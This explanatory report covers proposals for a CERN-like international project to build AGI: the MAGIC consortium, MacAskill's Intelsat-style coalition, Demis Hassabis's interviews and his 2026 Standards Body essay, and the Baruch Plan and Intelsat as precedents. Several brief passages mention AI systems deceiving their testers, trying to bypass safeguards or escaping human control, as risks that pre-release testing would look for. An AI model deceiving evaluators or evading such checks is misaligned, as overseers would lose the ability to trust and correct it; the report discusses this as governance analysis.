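# Proposals for a CERN-like international project to build the final stages of AGI

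## What a CERN for AGI would be

A "CERN for AGI" is a proposed project in which several governments would jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or at least take the last and most dangerous steps towards it. The name refers to CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states have run together since 1954. Supporters want one shared project in place of a race between companies or countries. The best known is Demis Hassabis, who leads the AI company Google DeepMind. A few researchers have written designs, one of which specifies voting shares and includes a draft treaty. The designs differ most over who would be in charge. A project that many states own could spread authority over AGI, but if it had no lawful rivals, it could also concentrate that authority in one place.

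### AGI and the last steps towards it

AGI means, roughly, AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work at least as well as people, but definitions vary. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, quote OpenAI's definition, which is highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. William MacAskill, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks humans can do, more cheaply than human workers at any level of expertise. A system that beat people at 60 per cent of such work would be AGI under OpenAI's definition but not under MacAskill's. The difference could matter in practice because MacAskill's draft treaty requires members to settle permanent terms within five years of AGI's arrival,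 or by 2045 if that comes sooner. If necessary, an expert committee decides whether AGI has arrived.

Developers train these systems by using thousands of specialised chips to repeatedly adjust the numbers inside a model, called its weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models, and frontier training means the very large computing runs that produce them.

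Hausenloy and colleagues argue that the last of these runs should be treated differently from the earlier ones because a model's abilities may grow quickly during training, nobody understands the computations inside it, and some abilities come to light only after millions of people have used it. Testing the finished model may therefore be too late. They compare biological weapons, which governments regulate before anyone has built one. The case for controlling training itself relies on sudden gains in the middle of a run, but their evidence for such gains is weaker than their evidence that some abilities are discovered late.

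MacAskill worries more about speed. Once AI systems can do AI research, progress might become very fast, in what is known as an intelligence explosion. His example is a year in which algorithmic efficiency improves by five orders of magnitude, so that developers need only a hundred-thousandth of the computation to get the same result. A developer in a tight race could not stop for a few months that year to check what it had built without falling behind, but one with no close rival could. If the explosion were large enough, the first project to build AGI might turn into a de facto world government. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) gives this possibility as a reason for a coalition of democracies to build AGI. Both worries are forecasts, and someone who rejects them has much less reason to want a joint project.

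### CERN as its treaty set it up

CERN took about five years to create. Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* reprints a message that the physicist Louis de Broglie sent to a European cultural conference at Lausanne in 1949 and a resolution that UNESCO passed at Florence in 1950. In February 1952 ten European states agreed in Geneva to plan an international laboratory. CVCE's *The European Organisation for Nuclear Research* recounts that scientists met in Copenhagen and Amsterdam later that year to settle the laboratory's aims and site. Twelve states signed the founding treaty in Paris on 1 July 1953, and it took effect in September 1954.

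That treaty, CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), is still the organisation's constitution, with amendments that took effect in 1971. Under Article II, CERN does nuclear research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character", has no concern with military work, and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Article III lets each state withhold information if it believes the release would harm its security. Because the founders kept secrets out of the joint work, they did not have to devise a way of sharing them.

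A Council governs CERN, and each member state has one vote. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority. The budget, large building programmes and the appointment of a Director-General need a two-thirds majority, and admitting a new state needs the consent of every member. States choose which programmes to join, including at least one from the basic list, and generally vote only on matters within those programmes. The Director-General and staff may not take instructions from any government.

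Each CERN member state has one vote, but its contribution depends on its net national income, and the Council resets the scale every three years. For 2026, CERN puts Germany's share at 20.4 per cent, or about 252 million Swiss francs, the United Kingdom's at 15.1 per cent and Estonia's at 0.17 per cent, out of a total of some 1.23 billion francs. Germany therefore pays roughly 120 times what Estonia pays. If all 25 members take part, 17 votes make up two-thirds, so the 17 smallest contributors, which together pay less than 23 per cent of the budget, could in principle pass a budget over the objections of the eight states that pay the rest. CERN has lasted for seventy years under this rule, which suggests that the political stakes of particle physics are low, at least compared with those of AGI.

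CERN is also run by a group of mostly European governments, though researchers from much of the world work there. According to CERN's *Our Member States*, the 25 members are European states plus Israel, and another eleven countries, including India and Brazil, are associates. The United States and Japan are observers for the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's biggest machine, and China has a cooperation agreement. More than 600 institutes and universities use the facilities. The United States and China, which Hausenloy and colleagues suggest as champions of an AGI project, have no vote at CERN.

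### Different projects under one name

"CERN for AI" is a broader term than "CERN for AGI". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible projects by their technical aims. The simplest would provide computing power for any large AI research project, much as a national supercomputer does now. A "CERN for AI for Good" would use its computing power for public goods such as clean energy or medical research. A joint safety laboratory would study how AI systems behave and how people can control them. A "CERN for Frontier AI" would train the most advanced models itself, aiming to do so safely and to share the benefits widely.

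In this report, only the frontier project counts as a CERN for AGI. Shared computing or a safety laboratory might change the incentives of the companies building frontier models, as Sastry and colleagues suggest, but would otherwise leave those companies much as before. A government could join either one without giving up any power over AI development at home. A frontier project would itself hold the most capable models. The most extensive designs would also make it unlawful to train frontier models elsewhere without the project's permission, a rule known as exclusivity. Most of the dispute about authority comes from this rule, which Sastry and colleagues do not include in their version.

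One institution could also take on several of these roles in turn. The consortium that Hausenloy and colleagues propose would begin with narrow systems for particular scientific problems, and would turn to powerful general-purpose systems only if the earlier work proved safe enough. The label can also refer to a regional project. Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* (2025) argues for European investment at a time when American companies were announcing enormous data centres, and says that newcomers can still enter the field. Catching up with American firms is a different aim from putting them under a common authority, and a politician who praises a "CERN for AI" may mean only the first.

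### The calls of 2023 and the two fullest designs

Sastry and colleagues cite works on an international AI megaproject from as early as 2019, before chatbots made the idea popular. In 2023 more prominent people joined the calls. That April, Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups and co-author of the annual State of AI Report, published an essay in the Financial Times that Sastry and colleagues count among the sources of the "CERN for AI" idea. According to Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023), Hogarth warned that God-like AI could escape human control, and he urged companies to collaborate instead of competing, spend more on safety research and accept some government oversight. He later chaired the British government's taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots.

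Hausenloy and colleagues list others who called for international bodies to govern AI around that time: the UN Secretary-General António Guterres, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the British prime minister Rishi Sunak. The bodies under discussion included inspectorates like the International Atomic Energy Agency and scientific panels like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Bodies of these kinds would not build AI, so not everyone on the list can be counted as a supporter of a joint laboratory.

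In October 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and it would work under tight security and share the benefits among its member states.

In January 2026, MacAskill proposed Intelsat for AGI, named after the organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. A coalition of democracies led by the United States would develop AGI together. The United States would decide most questions by majority but would need its partners' consent for the most important ones.

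Neither text is a finished plan. Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether a worldwide ban is politically feasible, and MacAskill describes his note as work in progress from research he does not currently plan to pursue. Neither proposal follows CERN closely. In MAGIC, CERN appears mainly in the footnotes, as an example of a laboratory that controls a technology by owning the one machine that can do the work. But CERN needs no law to keep that control, because its machine is too expensive to copy. CERN's Convention also requires its laboratories to avoid duplicating research in the members' own institutes, so members are expected to continue research of their own.

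### Where the comparison holds

The most obvious similarity between CERN and an AGI project is cost. States pooled their money for particle accelerators because universities, and some countries, could not afford them alone. Sastry and colleagues expect the same logic to apply to the computing clusters behind frontier models, and MacAskill estimates, from current trends, that the largest training run will cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. But the similarity is weaker than it looks, because private companies are already paying for these clusters. The Centre for Future Generations reports that Microsoft alone planned to spend 80 billion dollars on infrastructure in 2025, dozens of times what CERN's members contribute in a year. Pooling helps countries that could never afford a frontier programme, but is more of a convenience for the United States. MacAskill accepts that sharing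 costs would matter less if American leaders came to expect an intelligence explosion, since they would then be willing to bear much larger costs.

Pooled talent is a better argument. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Rose Hadshar, notes that AGI research talent is not exclusively American and that some researchers might be more willing to join a multinational project than an American one. Hausenloy and colleagues expect sole access to the largest machines to attract the best people, as CERN's collider attracts physicists. But CERN physicists can publish their findings and take them home, while scientists at MAGIC would have to sign non-disclosure agreements backed by the threat of prison and accept monitoring of their private lives and limits on where they could work afterwards. It is hard to say how many researchers would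 accept these conditions.

Another argument for an international project is legitimacy. When a private company makes decisions that could affect all of humanity, people can fairly ask what gives it the right. Sastry and colleagues think an international project would be less open to this objection, especially if its members were democratically accountable and came from every region of the world. That condition is hard to meet. CERN's twelve founders were all European, but outsiders had little reason to object because CERN didn't restrict what they could do. MacAskill's project would have nine founding states and would press everyone else to give up frontier training, and he concedes that so small a group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population.

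Sastry and colleagues also argue that a joint project could help rivals trust each other. Countries could raise their investments step by step, each watching whether the others did the same, and the more a country put into the joint project, the less likely it would be to have a secret one of similar size. They point to CERN, the International Space Station and the fusion reactor ITER as collaborations that included geopolitical rivals. CERN is the weakest of these examples because the Soviet Union and Russia never had a vote there. The Soviet Union had cooperation agreements with CERN from 1967, and Russia was an observer from 1991 to 2022.

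### Where it breaks down

CERN produces knowledge about particles, which is worth little to any one owner and which its members give away. AGI would be a general-purpose technology, and MacAskill and Hadshar expect people to use it mainly for commerce. Members of an AGI project would share the costs but also want a share of the profits, and a scale based on national income does not settle how to divide profits. CERN's founders also had no existing industry to deal with, whereas companies lead AGI development and own almost all of the specialised chips. Governments would have to hire those companies, buy them out or regulate them before there was anything to run jointly.

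AGI's military uses would also complicate an international project. MacAskill and Hadshar list intelligence analysis, cyber attack and defence, the control of drones and weapons research. CERN avoids this problem by refusing military work, but a system able to do nearly all mental work could do military work whatever the project's charter said. A government with a lead would be reluctant to share its technology, and MacAskill and Hadshar warn that laws against passing such technology abroad could hinder even willing governments. They propose keeping the membership small, perhaps with full technical access for a few founders and less for later members, but this gives up some of the broad participation that made the project attractive.

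CERN and a CERN for AGI would differ most in how openly they publish. Hausenloy and colleagues describe a technique that would let a smaller model match a larger one. A safety researcher might welcome it because the smaller model is easier to understand, but applying it to the largest existing models could make them far more capable. They therefore conclude that MAGIC should vet its research before showing it even to scientists from member states. Sastry and colleagues would consider publishing a model's weights once the risk was low enough, perhaps after better models had overtaken it. Until then, they would let customers use the model remotely or send the weights to licensed bodies with very strong security. Hausenloy and colleagues claim in a footnote, without citing a source, that CERN scientists who handle classified information need a security clearance. Even if some do, CERN would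 still be far more open than a laboratory that is secret by default.

Because CERN publishes its results, outsiders can judge whether its members' money was well spent. An AGI laboratory would also lose this check, since it could not show outsiders its most important work. They would have to rely on its governing body, which would hold far more power than CERN's Council does. Sastry and colleagues say that a CERN for AI could be among the most radical expansions of the power of international organisations in history. They warn that, in the worst case, an oppressive or illegitimate government could end up with a monopoly on the technology. They also find no broad agreement on how to govern such a body, and doubt that existing proposals give a satisfactory answer.

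## Demis Hassabis's calls and how they changed by 2026

Hassabis usually raises the CERN idea briefly in interviews, without saying who would own the laboratory, which countries would vote in it or whether anyone else could still train frontier models. His detailed written proposal, from July 2026, is instead for an American body that would test the models companies build. The two ideas would give authority over AGI to different institutions, so it matters whether the second has replaced the first.

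### Interviews in 2024 and 2025

In August 2024, Hassabis told the mathematician Hannah Fry on Google DeepMind's podcast that he still considered a CERN for AI the best path for the final few years of the AGI project, because it would improve safety (*Unreasonably Effective AI with Demis Hassabis*, 2024).

He also suggested that once countries had cooperated to build AGI on designs they knew to be safe, and the world had come through that stage, different people and countries could have AGIs of their own. The joint project would then be temporary, which would ease the worry about concentrated power because nobody would keep the only AGI. But he didn't explain who would declare the stage over, or why the people in control of the project would give up that control.

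His views on ordinary regulation were cautious at the time. He wanted governments to update their existing rules for fields such as health and transport, test the most capable systems, and write new rules perhaps a couple of years later, when the risks were clearer. He most wanted tests for deception, because a system that can deceive its testers could also fool them on other tests. His 2026 essay kept to that timetable almost exactly and included these tests.

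By February 2025 Hassabis was less hopeful about governments. Axios interviewed him for *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) at the AI summit in Paris, where the United States and Britain refused to sign a communiqué on AI safety that critics already considered toothless. He said that rules for AI had to be international, or nations would compete, and he took the world's record on climate as a bad sign. He wanted governments, companies, academics and civil society involved, but Axios noted that he had no specific plan for this.

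That July the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether governments would turn AI into a new Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb. According to *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, he hoped not, calling it dangerous and the wrong use of the technology. He hoped for something "more like a CERN project", in which the world's best minds would carefully complete the final steps before anyone deployed the result. He qualified this with "if needed" and said the current political climate made cooperation difficult. In the meantime he wanted researchers in different countries, and the heads of the leading laboratories, to keep talking to one another.

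Later in the same conversation, while discussing how to keep powerful systems from criminals and rogue states, he said that the problem might require the United States and China at least to agree on some basic standards. He didn't connect this to the laboratory, though the two were linked six months later.

### Davos, January 2026

At the World Economic Forum in Davos, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company in the world were willing to pause, so that regulation and society could catch up. He said he thought he would. He had always dreamed that people would collaborate scientifically as AGI came near, he said, and he sometimes talked about "an international CERN equivalent for AI" to do the final steps. Philosophers, social scientists and economists would work alongside the engineers to decide what people wanted from the technology.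 Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026) dates the interview to 20 January, and Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?* quotes the answer at length.

Hassabis added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be no use unless the whole world agreed on at least some minimum standards. He said international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment" and would have to improve before the final steps to AGI could be rigorous and scientific.

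Nonzero pointed out that a pause on these terms is easy to endorse because nobody expects the other players to agree to one soon. The objection is fair, as the answer required nothing of Google that week, committed Hassabis to very little, and left governments to act first. He may still have been sincere, since he had described much the same arrangement in 2024 and 2025 without anyone asking him about a hypothetical pause.

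Hassabis appeared at Davos again with Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic. According to the transcript in Gee (2026), *Letters #314/315*, Hassabis called international cooperation on "minimum safety standards for deployment" vitally needed and thought a slightly slower pace might be good for society. The moderator brought up his wish for a CERN-like organisation and called it "a million years from where we are in the real world". Amodei, who expected AI to outdo people at everything in perhaps one or two years, wished he had the five to ten years Hassabis expected. But he said he could not slow down because America's adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. He preferred to stop selling them chips.

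Hassabis and Amodei agreed that slower AI development would be better, but disagreed about what to do while slowing down was impossible. According to Nonzero, Amodei argued in a 2024 essay that a coalition of democracies should gain a lasting lead in AI and use it to make authoritarian states give up competing. That plan is closer to MacAskill's American-led coalition than to anything Hassabis has described, since Hassabis spoke of the whole world without naming a bloc of countries.

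Hassabis's remarks there also bear on when the "final steps" would begin. He stood by his earlier forecast of a 50 per cent chance that a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have would exist by the end of the decade. He also counted robotics and other physical AI as part of AGI, a higher bar than the definitions OpenAI and MacAskill use. If a joint project waited for AGI as he defines it, companies might already have reached it by their own definitions.

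### The essay of July 2026

In the spring he began to sound more urgent. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported in May that he thought AGI could arrive in four years or sooner and was growing confident that the industry had found the right technical path. In a conversation that the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) published in June, he worried about a "race to the bottom" among the top laboratories and asked for regulation that could adapt quickly enough to keep up.

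The American government had meanwhile started intervening in individual model releases. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), an export-control order in June froze Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis called the crackdown "a bit of a wake-up call". He had already spent months briefing the Trump administration, other laboratory heads and European officials on his own plan.

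On 14 July, Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which proposes that the United States set up a Standards Body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that regulates Wall Street and is supervised by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Industry would probably provide most of the funding, which would have to be enough to hire leading engineers and pay for the computing power needed for testing. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted independent members, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, to hold a majority on the board. Industry, government and open-source developers would also have seats.

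The body would first choose a set of benchmarks and a passing mark. Any model that reached the mark would count as "Frontier-class", and its maker would become a "Frontier Lab", regardless of its country or whether it published the model's weights. Models below the mark, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The body would encourage Frontier Labs to publish technical details of their models, vet key staff, keep their own systems secure and spend enough on safety research.

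Frontier Labs would also submit each new model for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test it for skill at cyber attacks and for biological dangers, and look for signs that it deceives people or tries to bypass its safeguards. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories would help where national security was involved. Hassabis suggests revising the tests perhaps every quarter at first. The body would consult the companies on the early versions, but in time it should write its own tests and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

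Review would be voluntary at first. Hassabis writes that the rules could quickly become formal once the tests had proved "effective and robust". A frontier model would then have to pass the tests before its maker could deploy it in the United States. He told Axios he wanted the body at work within months, ideally before the end of the year.

Hassabis adds, in a single clause, that the body's role could expand to "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs" if the situation became serious enough. He doesn't say who would decide that it had, what evidence they would need, or whether a company could refuse. This is the part of the essay closest to the pause he discussed at Davos, and also the least developed.

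### How testing a model differs from building it

Suppose a company plans to release a new model on 1 June. Under the July proposal, the company alone has decided how large the training run should be and what the model should learn to do. In early May it has a finished model and holds the weights, and the Standards Body begins its tests. If the tests show that the model is good at breaking into computer networks, the company can add safeguards and try again. Once the rules are compulsory, a model that keeps failing stays off the American market. But the company still has the model, and the proposal doesn't stop its staff from using it, for example to do AI research, while rival companies train their own models.

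In a joint laboratory, the governments that own the project would decide before a training run, through whatever voting rule they had agreed, whether it should happen at all. The project's own staff would train the model and could pause partway through to examine it. The project would hold the weights, so a dangerous model would not remain with a company that had paid for it and wanted to sell it. If the project had exclusivity, a decision to stop would halt the work everywhere, at least among those who obeyed, but otherwise other developers would continue.

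A testing body therefore has much less power than a joint laboratory, which is partly an advantage. It could block a sale but could not use the model to make money or win a war. If it judged badly, several companies would still be building systems in different ways, and one of them might notice the mistake. A single laboratory would have no outside developers to notice its mistakes, and whoever took control of it would also control the technology.

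A drawback is that the tests may come too late. Reviewing a finished model does not address the sudden gains during training that worry Hausenloy and colleagues, or an intelligence explosion that starts inside a company long before release. Hassabis shares some of this concern, writing that people will need strong safeguards to keep control of systems that improve themselves. Of the powers he proposes for the body, only the slowdown would affect work inside the laboratories in time.

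A joint project gives its member states a say, however unequal, but Hassabis proposes no seats for foreign governments on the Standards Body. He would still apply its rules to frontier models from any country, so a French or Chinese company that wanted American customers would have to satisfy an American board. Several companies would keep control of their own models, which would spread authority within the industry.

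That authority would have limits. According to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*, it is unclear why China would heed an American standards body. A Chinese company could sell elsewhere, or publish its weights for anyone to download, which would make them nearly impossible to keep out of the United States. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months open-source models beyond any government's control could have dangerous capabilities, so the proposal is weakest against one of the threats he considers most urgent.

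### A first step or a replacement

Hassabis never mentions CERN in the essay, but he calls the American body a starting point for shared international standards and hopes it will lead countries to agree on how to manage the worst risks and ensure that everyone benefits. Near the end he asks for a shared global framework and for "the best minds" to work together, which is close to the language he used for the laboratory.

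The main reason to see the July proposal as a first step toward a joint project is what Hassabis said at Davos. He told Chang that the world would have to agree on minimum standards before anyone could take the final steps rigorously, and that it had not done so. The proposal would create such standards in one country and offer them to the rest of the world. A body that had tested every frontier model would also know which companies were close to AGI and how dangerous their systems were, which any joint project would need to know. On this reading, Hassabis has kept his goal and started with the part that one government can do alone.

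However, the essay doesn't explain how the standards would lead to a joint project. They would let companies keep building AGI separately and more safely, which removes some of the reason to merge their efforts. Hassabis also expects the Frontier Lab label to carry prestige, so companies would lose something by giving it up. The new scheme leaves out the broader discussion as well. In the project he described at Davos, philosophers and economists would help decide what AGI was for. In the essay he still says that technologists shouldn't settle such questions alone, but he proposes a technical body and leaves those questions to society at large.

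Hassabis's own forecast makes this sequence harder to believe. CERN took about five years to set up, and its founders weren't trying to include a rival superpower. If AGI is four years away or less, there isn't time, without a slowdown, to set up an American body, persuade other countries to adopt its standards and then negotiate a joint laboratory. The outcome therefore depends mostly on a slowdown, which he mentions coordinating but doesn't explain. If a slowdown held, the Standards Body could lead to a CERN for AGI. Otherwise it would replace that project, whatever Hassabis intends, because companies would build the final stages before negotiations finished.

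### Reactions and his conflict of interest

Other company heads were friendly to the essay. Altman called it "a thoughtful proposal", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Future is not yet written’*. Amodei had already called for binding rules, enforced by an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration with the power to block unsafe models. According to Axios, his plan and Hassabis's differed mainly in who would hold the authority.

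People who think AGI might kill everyone were less satisfied. Zvi Mowshowitz collected several of their responses in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was glad that Hassabis acknowledged the race, but disappointed that the proposed body would find out whether models are dangerous with "no plan for what to do once they are". That is a little too harsh, since a compulsory test would keep a failed model off the market and the body might be able to call a slowdown. But Soares is right that there is no plan for the model itself, which would stay with the company that made it. Aaron Scher called the proposal far too little and too late. Both also complained that Hassabis writes that "the experts disagree" without adding that they disagree about the odds of catastrophe, which some put at 5 per cent and others at 50 or far higher.

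Hassabis also had an interest in the outcome, because when he published the essay he was chief executive of Google DeepMind, which competes with the companies the body would test. Those companies would fund the body, sit on its board and help write its first tests, and an industry this involved in its own regulation can often shape the rules in its favour. A large company can also handle a month's delay and staff a team to deal with the testers more easily than a newcomer that has just crossed the frontier threshold.

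The proposal would bind Google too. Its Gemini models would go through the same tests, and Google would have to slow down when the others did. The independent majority, the secret tests and the exemption for smaller developers would limit how the big companies could use their influence. This is decent evidence that Hassabis means what he says. It is weaker evidence that the rules would be neutral, because a slowdown that binds everyone equally also tends to preserve the companies' ranking. At Davos he had said he was always confident that Google would get back to the top. A CERN for AGI would require much more of Google, which would have to hand over its best researchers and its lead to an institution it did not own.

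It is also unclear how far Hassabis can speak for Google. When he sold DeepMind to the company, he obtained a pledge that nobody would use its AI for military purposes or weapons. TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* reports that the pledge is gone and that Google sells its services, including DeepMind's AI, to the US and Israeli militaries. Mowshowitz also covers the resignation of Alex Turner, who says he tried and failed to stop Google from letting the US Department of War use its models for essentially any purpose. In August 2026 Hassabis moved from chief executive to chair of Google DeepMind and became chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, so he still has a stake in the race. The loss of the pledge is a good reason to want the rules in law, where a later change of policy at Google could not undo them.

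## Earlier joint projects used as models: the Baruch Plan, Intelsat and ITER

Neither of Hassabis's ideas specifies who would own the work, or what would happen to a country that carried on alone. Governments have negotiated both questions before for other technologies. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed a United Nations authority that would own all dangerous atomic work, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. In 1964 the United States and its allies founded Intelsat, a single satellite network that had almost no international competitors for over a decade. Seven members, including the United States, China and Russia, are building the fusion reactor ITER in France. ITER has no monopoly and is many years late.

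### The Baruch Plan

At the end of 1945, only the United States had atomic bombs. That December, the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers proposed a UN commission on the control of atomic energy, and the General Assembly created it a month later. To prepare the American position, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal asked a group of experts led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer for a plan. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the resulting plan the most detailed proposal for international control produced in the United States.

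The experts thought that inspection alone would not be enough. They wanted a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, to own the world's raw materials for bombs, run the mines and refineries, and do all the work that had military uses. Countries could still have power stations, running on fuel that the Authority had "denatured" so that nobody could use it in a weapon. Zaidi and Dafoe note that such denaturing isn't technically possible, though people then believed it was. An AGI project would also need to separate dangerous work from harmless work, and its founders could make a similar mistake.

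Bernard Baruch, a financier and the American delegate, presented a revised plan on 14 June 1946. In his speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he asked for an authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that might threaten world security, license and inspect the rest, and be the only body allowed to research atomic explosives. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, his plan left more of the mining and refining to private industry than Oppenheimer's group had proposed.

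Baruch expected the Authority's legal monopoly on running dangerous plants to make cheating easier to spot. Any such plant run by someone else would be evidence of a violation, and inspectors wouldn't have to work out what its owner meant to do with it. He also thought the Authority had to lead the world in atomic knowledge, or it would fail to recognise misuse. This is an argument for an international body that does research as well as policing other people's, and it applies quite directly to AGI.

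The plan would have spread the Authority's plants and stockpiles around the world, which Oppenheimer's group wanted so that no country would be left with all of them if the Authority or the UN collapsed. But a government could seize the plants on its own soil, and Baruch estimated that it might then have a bomb within twelve months, compared with several years for a country starting from nothing.

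Any punishment would therefore have to come quickly. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a state only if all five great powers agreed, so each of them could veto action against itself. Baruch wanted to remove the veto for atomic energy alone. According to Time's *Faces to the Sun*, the delegates received his speech warmly, but many privately called the clause removing the veto "unrealistic". Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that the veto was worth much to either side, because if the system had broken down, the only real sanction would have been a threat of war, which any country could make without a vote.

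The order of the steps in the Baruch Plan probably mattered more. The Soviet Union would first have to accept a survey of its resources. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the controls were working and the penalties were in place. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have withdrawn partway through after giving up very little. If they had, the Soviet Union could not have taken back what the surveyors had learned.

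Five days after Baruch's speech the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Every country would renounce atomic weapons and destroy its stocks within three months, each would set its own penalties for violations, and the Security Council veto would stay. The United States would not accept this either. OSTI's *International control*, a US government history, explains that American forces were demobilising fast and that Washington saw the bomb as its protection against Soviet troops in Europe.

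The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents from Stalin's personal archive that show the Soviet side. In October 1946 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the plan as a way of preserving the American monopoly and warned that other countries might answer atomic bombs with their own. A scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation complained that his government seemed to oppose verification altogether. Stalin then approved a proposal for inspection bodies, but within the Security Council system. In August 1945 he had started a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up.

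At the end of the year the commission approved its report, which included Baruch's proposals, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and it was never adopted.

It is hard to tell from the Baruch Plan's failure whether a fairer plan would have worked. Zaidi and Dafoe think that any of several causes could have made the talks fail, and they report that by the middle of 1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* concludes that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would benefit humanity. Both sides did resist, since the United States wouldn't hand over its bombs first and the Soviet Union wouldn't open its territory first. The Soviet objection also had some merit, because the plan would have let the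 United States keep its lead for an uncertain period in return for a promise to give up its bombs later. China could make the same complaint about a joint project that started with American models in American hands.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and Britain followed in 1952. Zaidi and Dafoe count fewer than 20 atomic bombs in the world in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959. In 1957 governments settled for the International Atomic Energy Agency, a much weaker body than the one the Baruch Plan had proposed. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial controls like these may be far more feasible than a monopoly on a dangerous technology, including superintelligent AI, though three countries already had the bomb when these controls arrived.

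### How Intelsat began

In 1960 AT&T, which handled almost all international calls from the United States, told regulators that it planned a satellite system. It was working on medium-altitude satellites, and most of the traffic that would pay for them ran between America and Europe. The American government wanted a network that also reached developing countries, partly to win them over from the Soviet Union, and it disliked the idea of an AT&T monopoly. Forethought's history traces the government's public commitment to May 1961, when President Kennedy announced plans for a moon landing and a global satellite system.

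The Communications Satellite Act of August 1962 provided for a private company, Comsat, to build a satellite system with other countries. Telephone and telegraph companies could hold half of its shares and the public the other half, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. According to COMSAT (1978), the company was formed in February 1963 with instructions to establish the network as quickly as practicable.

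The United States had not consulted its allies before passing the Act. It then kept the talks small, leaving out the UN and the developing countries, which it expected to demand one vote per country. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised they lacked the technology and negotiated as a bloc. The Americans insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. The interim agreements opened for signature in Washington on 20 August 1964, two years after the Act, and according to Satellite Today's *SSPI Timeline* (2010) they took effect immediately for eleven of the first fifteen countries to sign.

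### Who could outvote whom

Under Intelsat's interim agreement, published by the UK Foreign Office as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), each member had a quota that fixed its share of the construction costs and ownership and its votes on the governing committee. The negotiators based the quotas on estimates of international telephone traffic, but they also counted domestic calls over more than two thousand kilometres, which raised the American share because of calls to places like Hawaii. When new members joined, everyone's quota would shrink in proportion, but the newcomers' original quotas could not total more than 17 per cent.

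| Share of votes (per cent) | Founding quotas, 1964 | After newcomers take 17 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| United Kingdom | 8.4 | 7.0 |
| France | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| West Germany | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan together | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Twelve smaller European founders together | 9.9 | 8.2 |
| Newcomers together | 0 | 17.0 |

The United States was guaranteed a majority in Intelsat for as long as the interim agreements lasted. The treaty's annex gives its opening share as 61.0 per cent, which the maximum reduction of 17 per cent would lower to 50.6. Forethought gives the opening share as 60.1 per cent and the minimum as 50.5, but 60.1 reduced by 17 per cent is 49.9. The 60.1 is probably 61.0 with its digits transposed, since the nineteen quotas in the annex add up to exactly 100 only with 61.0.

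The committee had to seek unanimity first, and it usually succeeded. If it failed, ordinary business needed only a majority of the votes cast, which the United States could supply alone. For fourteen listed matters, including the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts and the charges for using the system, the United States needed at least 12.5 votes from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 between them, so it needed some European support. Britain, France and West Germany still couldn't block a decision alone, because the United States could draw on the remaining members' 18.4 votes. The other members couldn't decide any of the fourteen matters without the United States either, because the rule required more votes than the largest member had, and together they had only 39.

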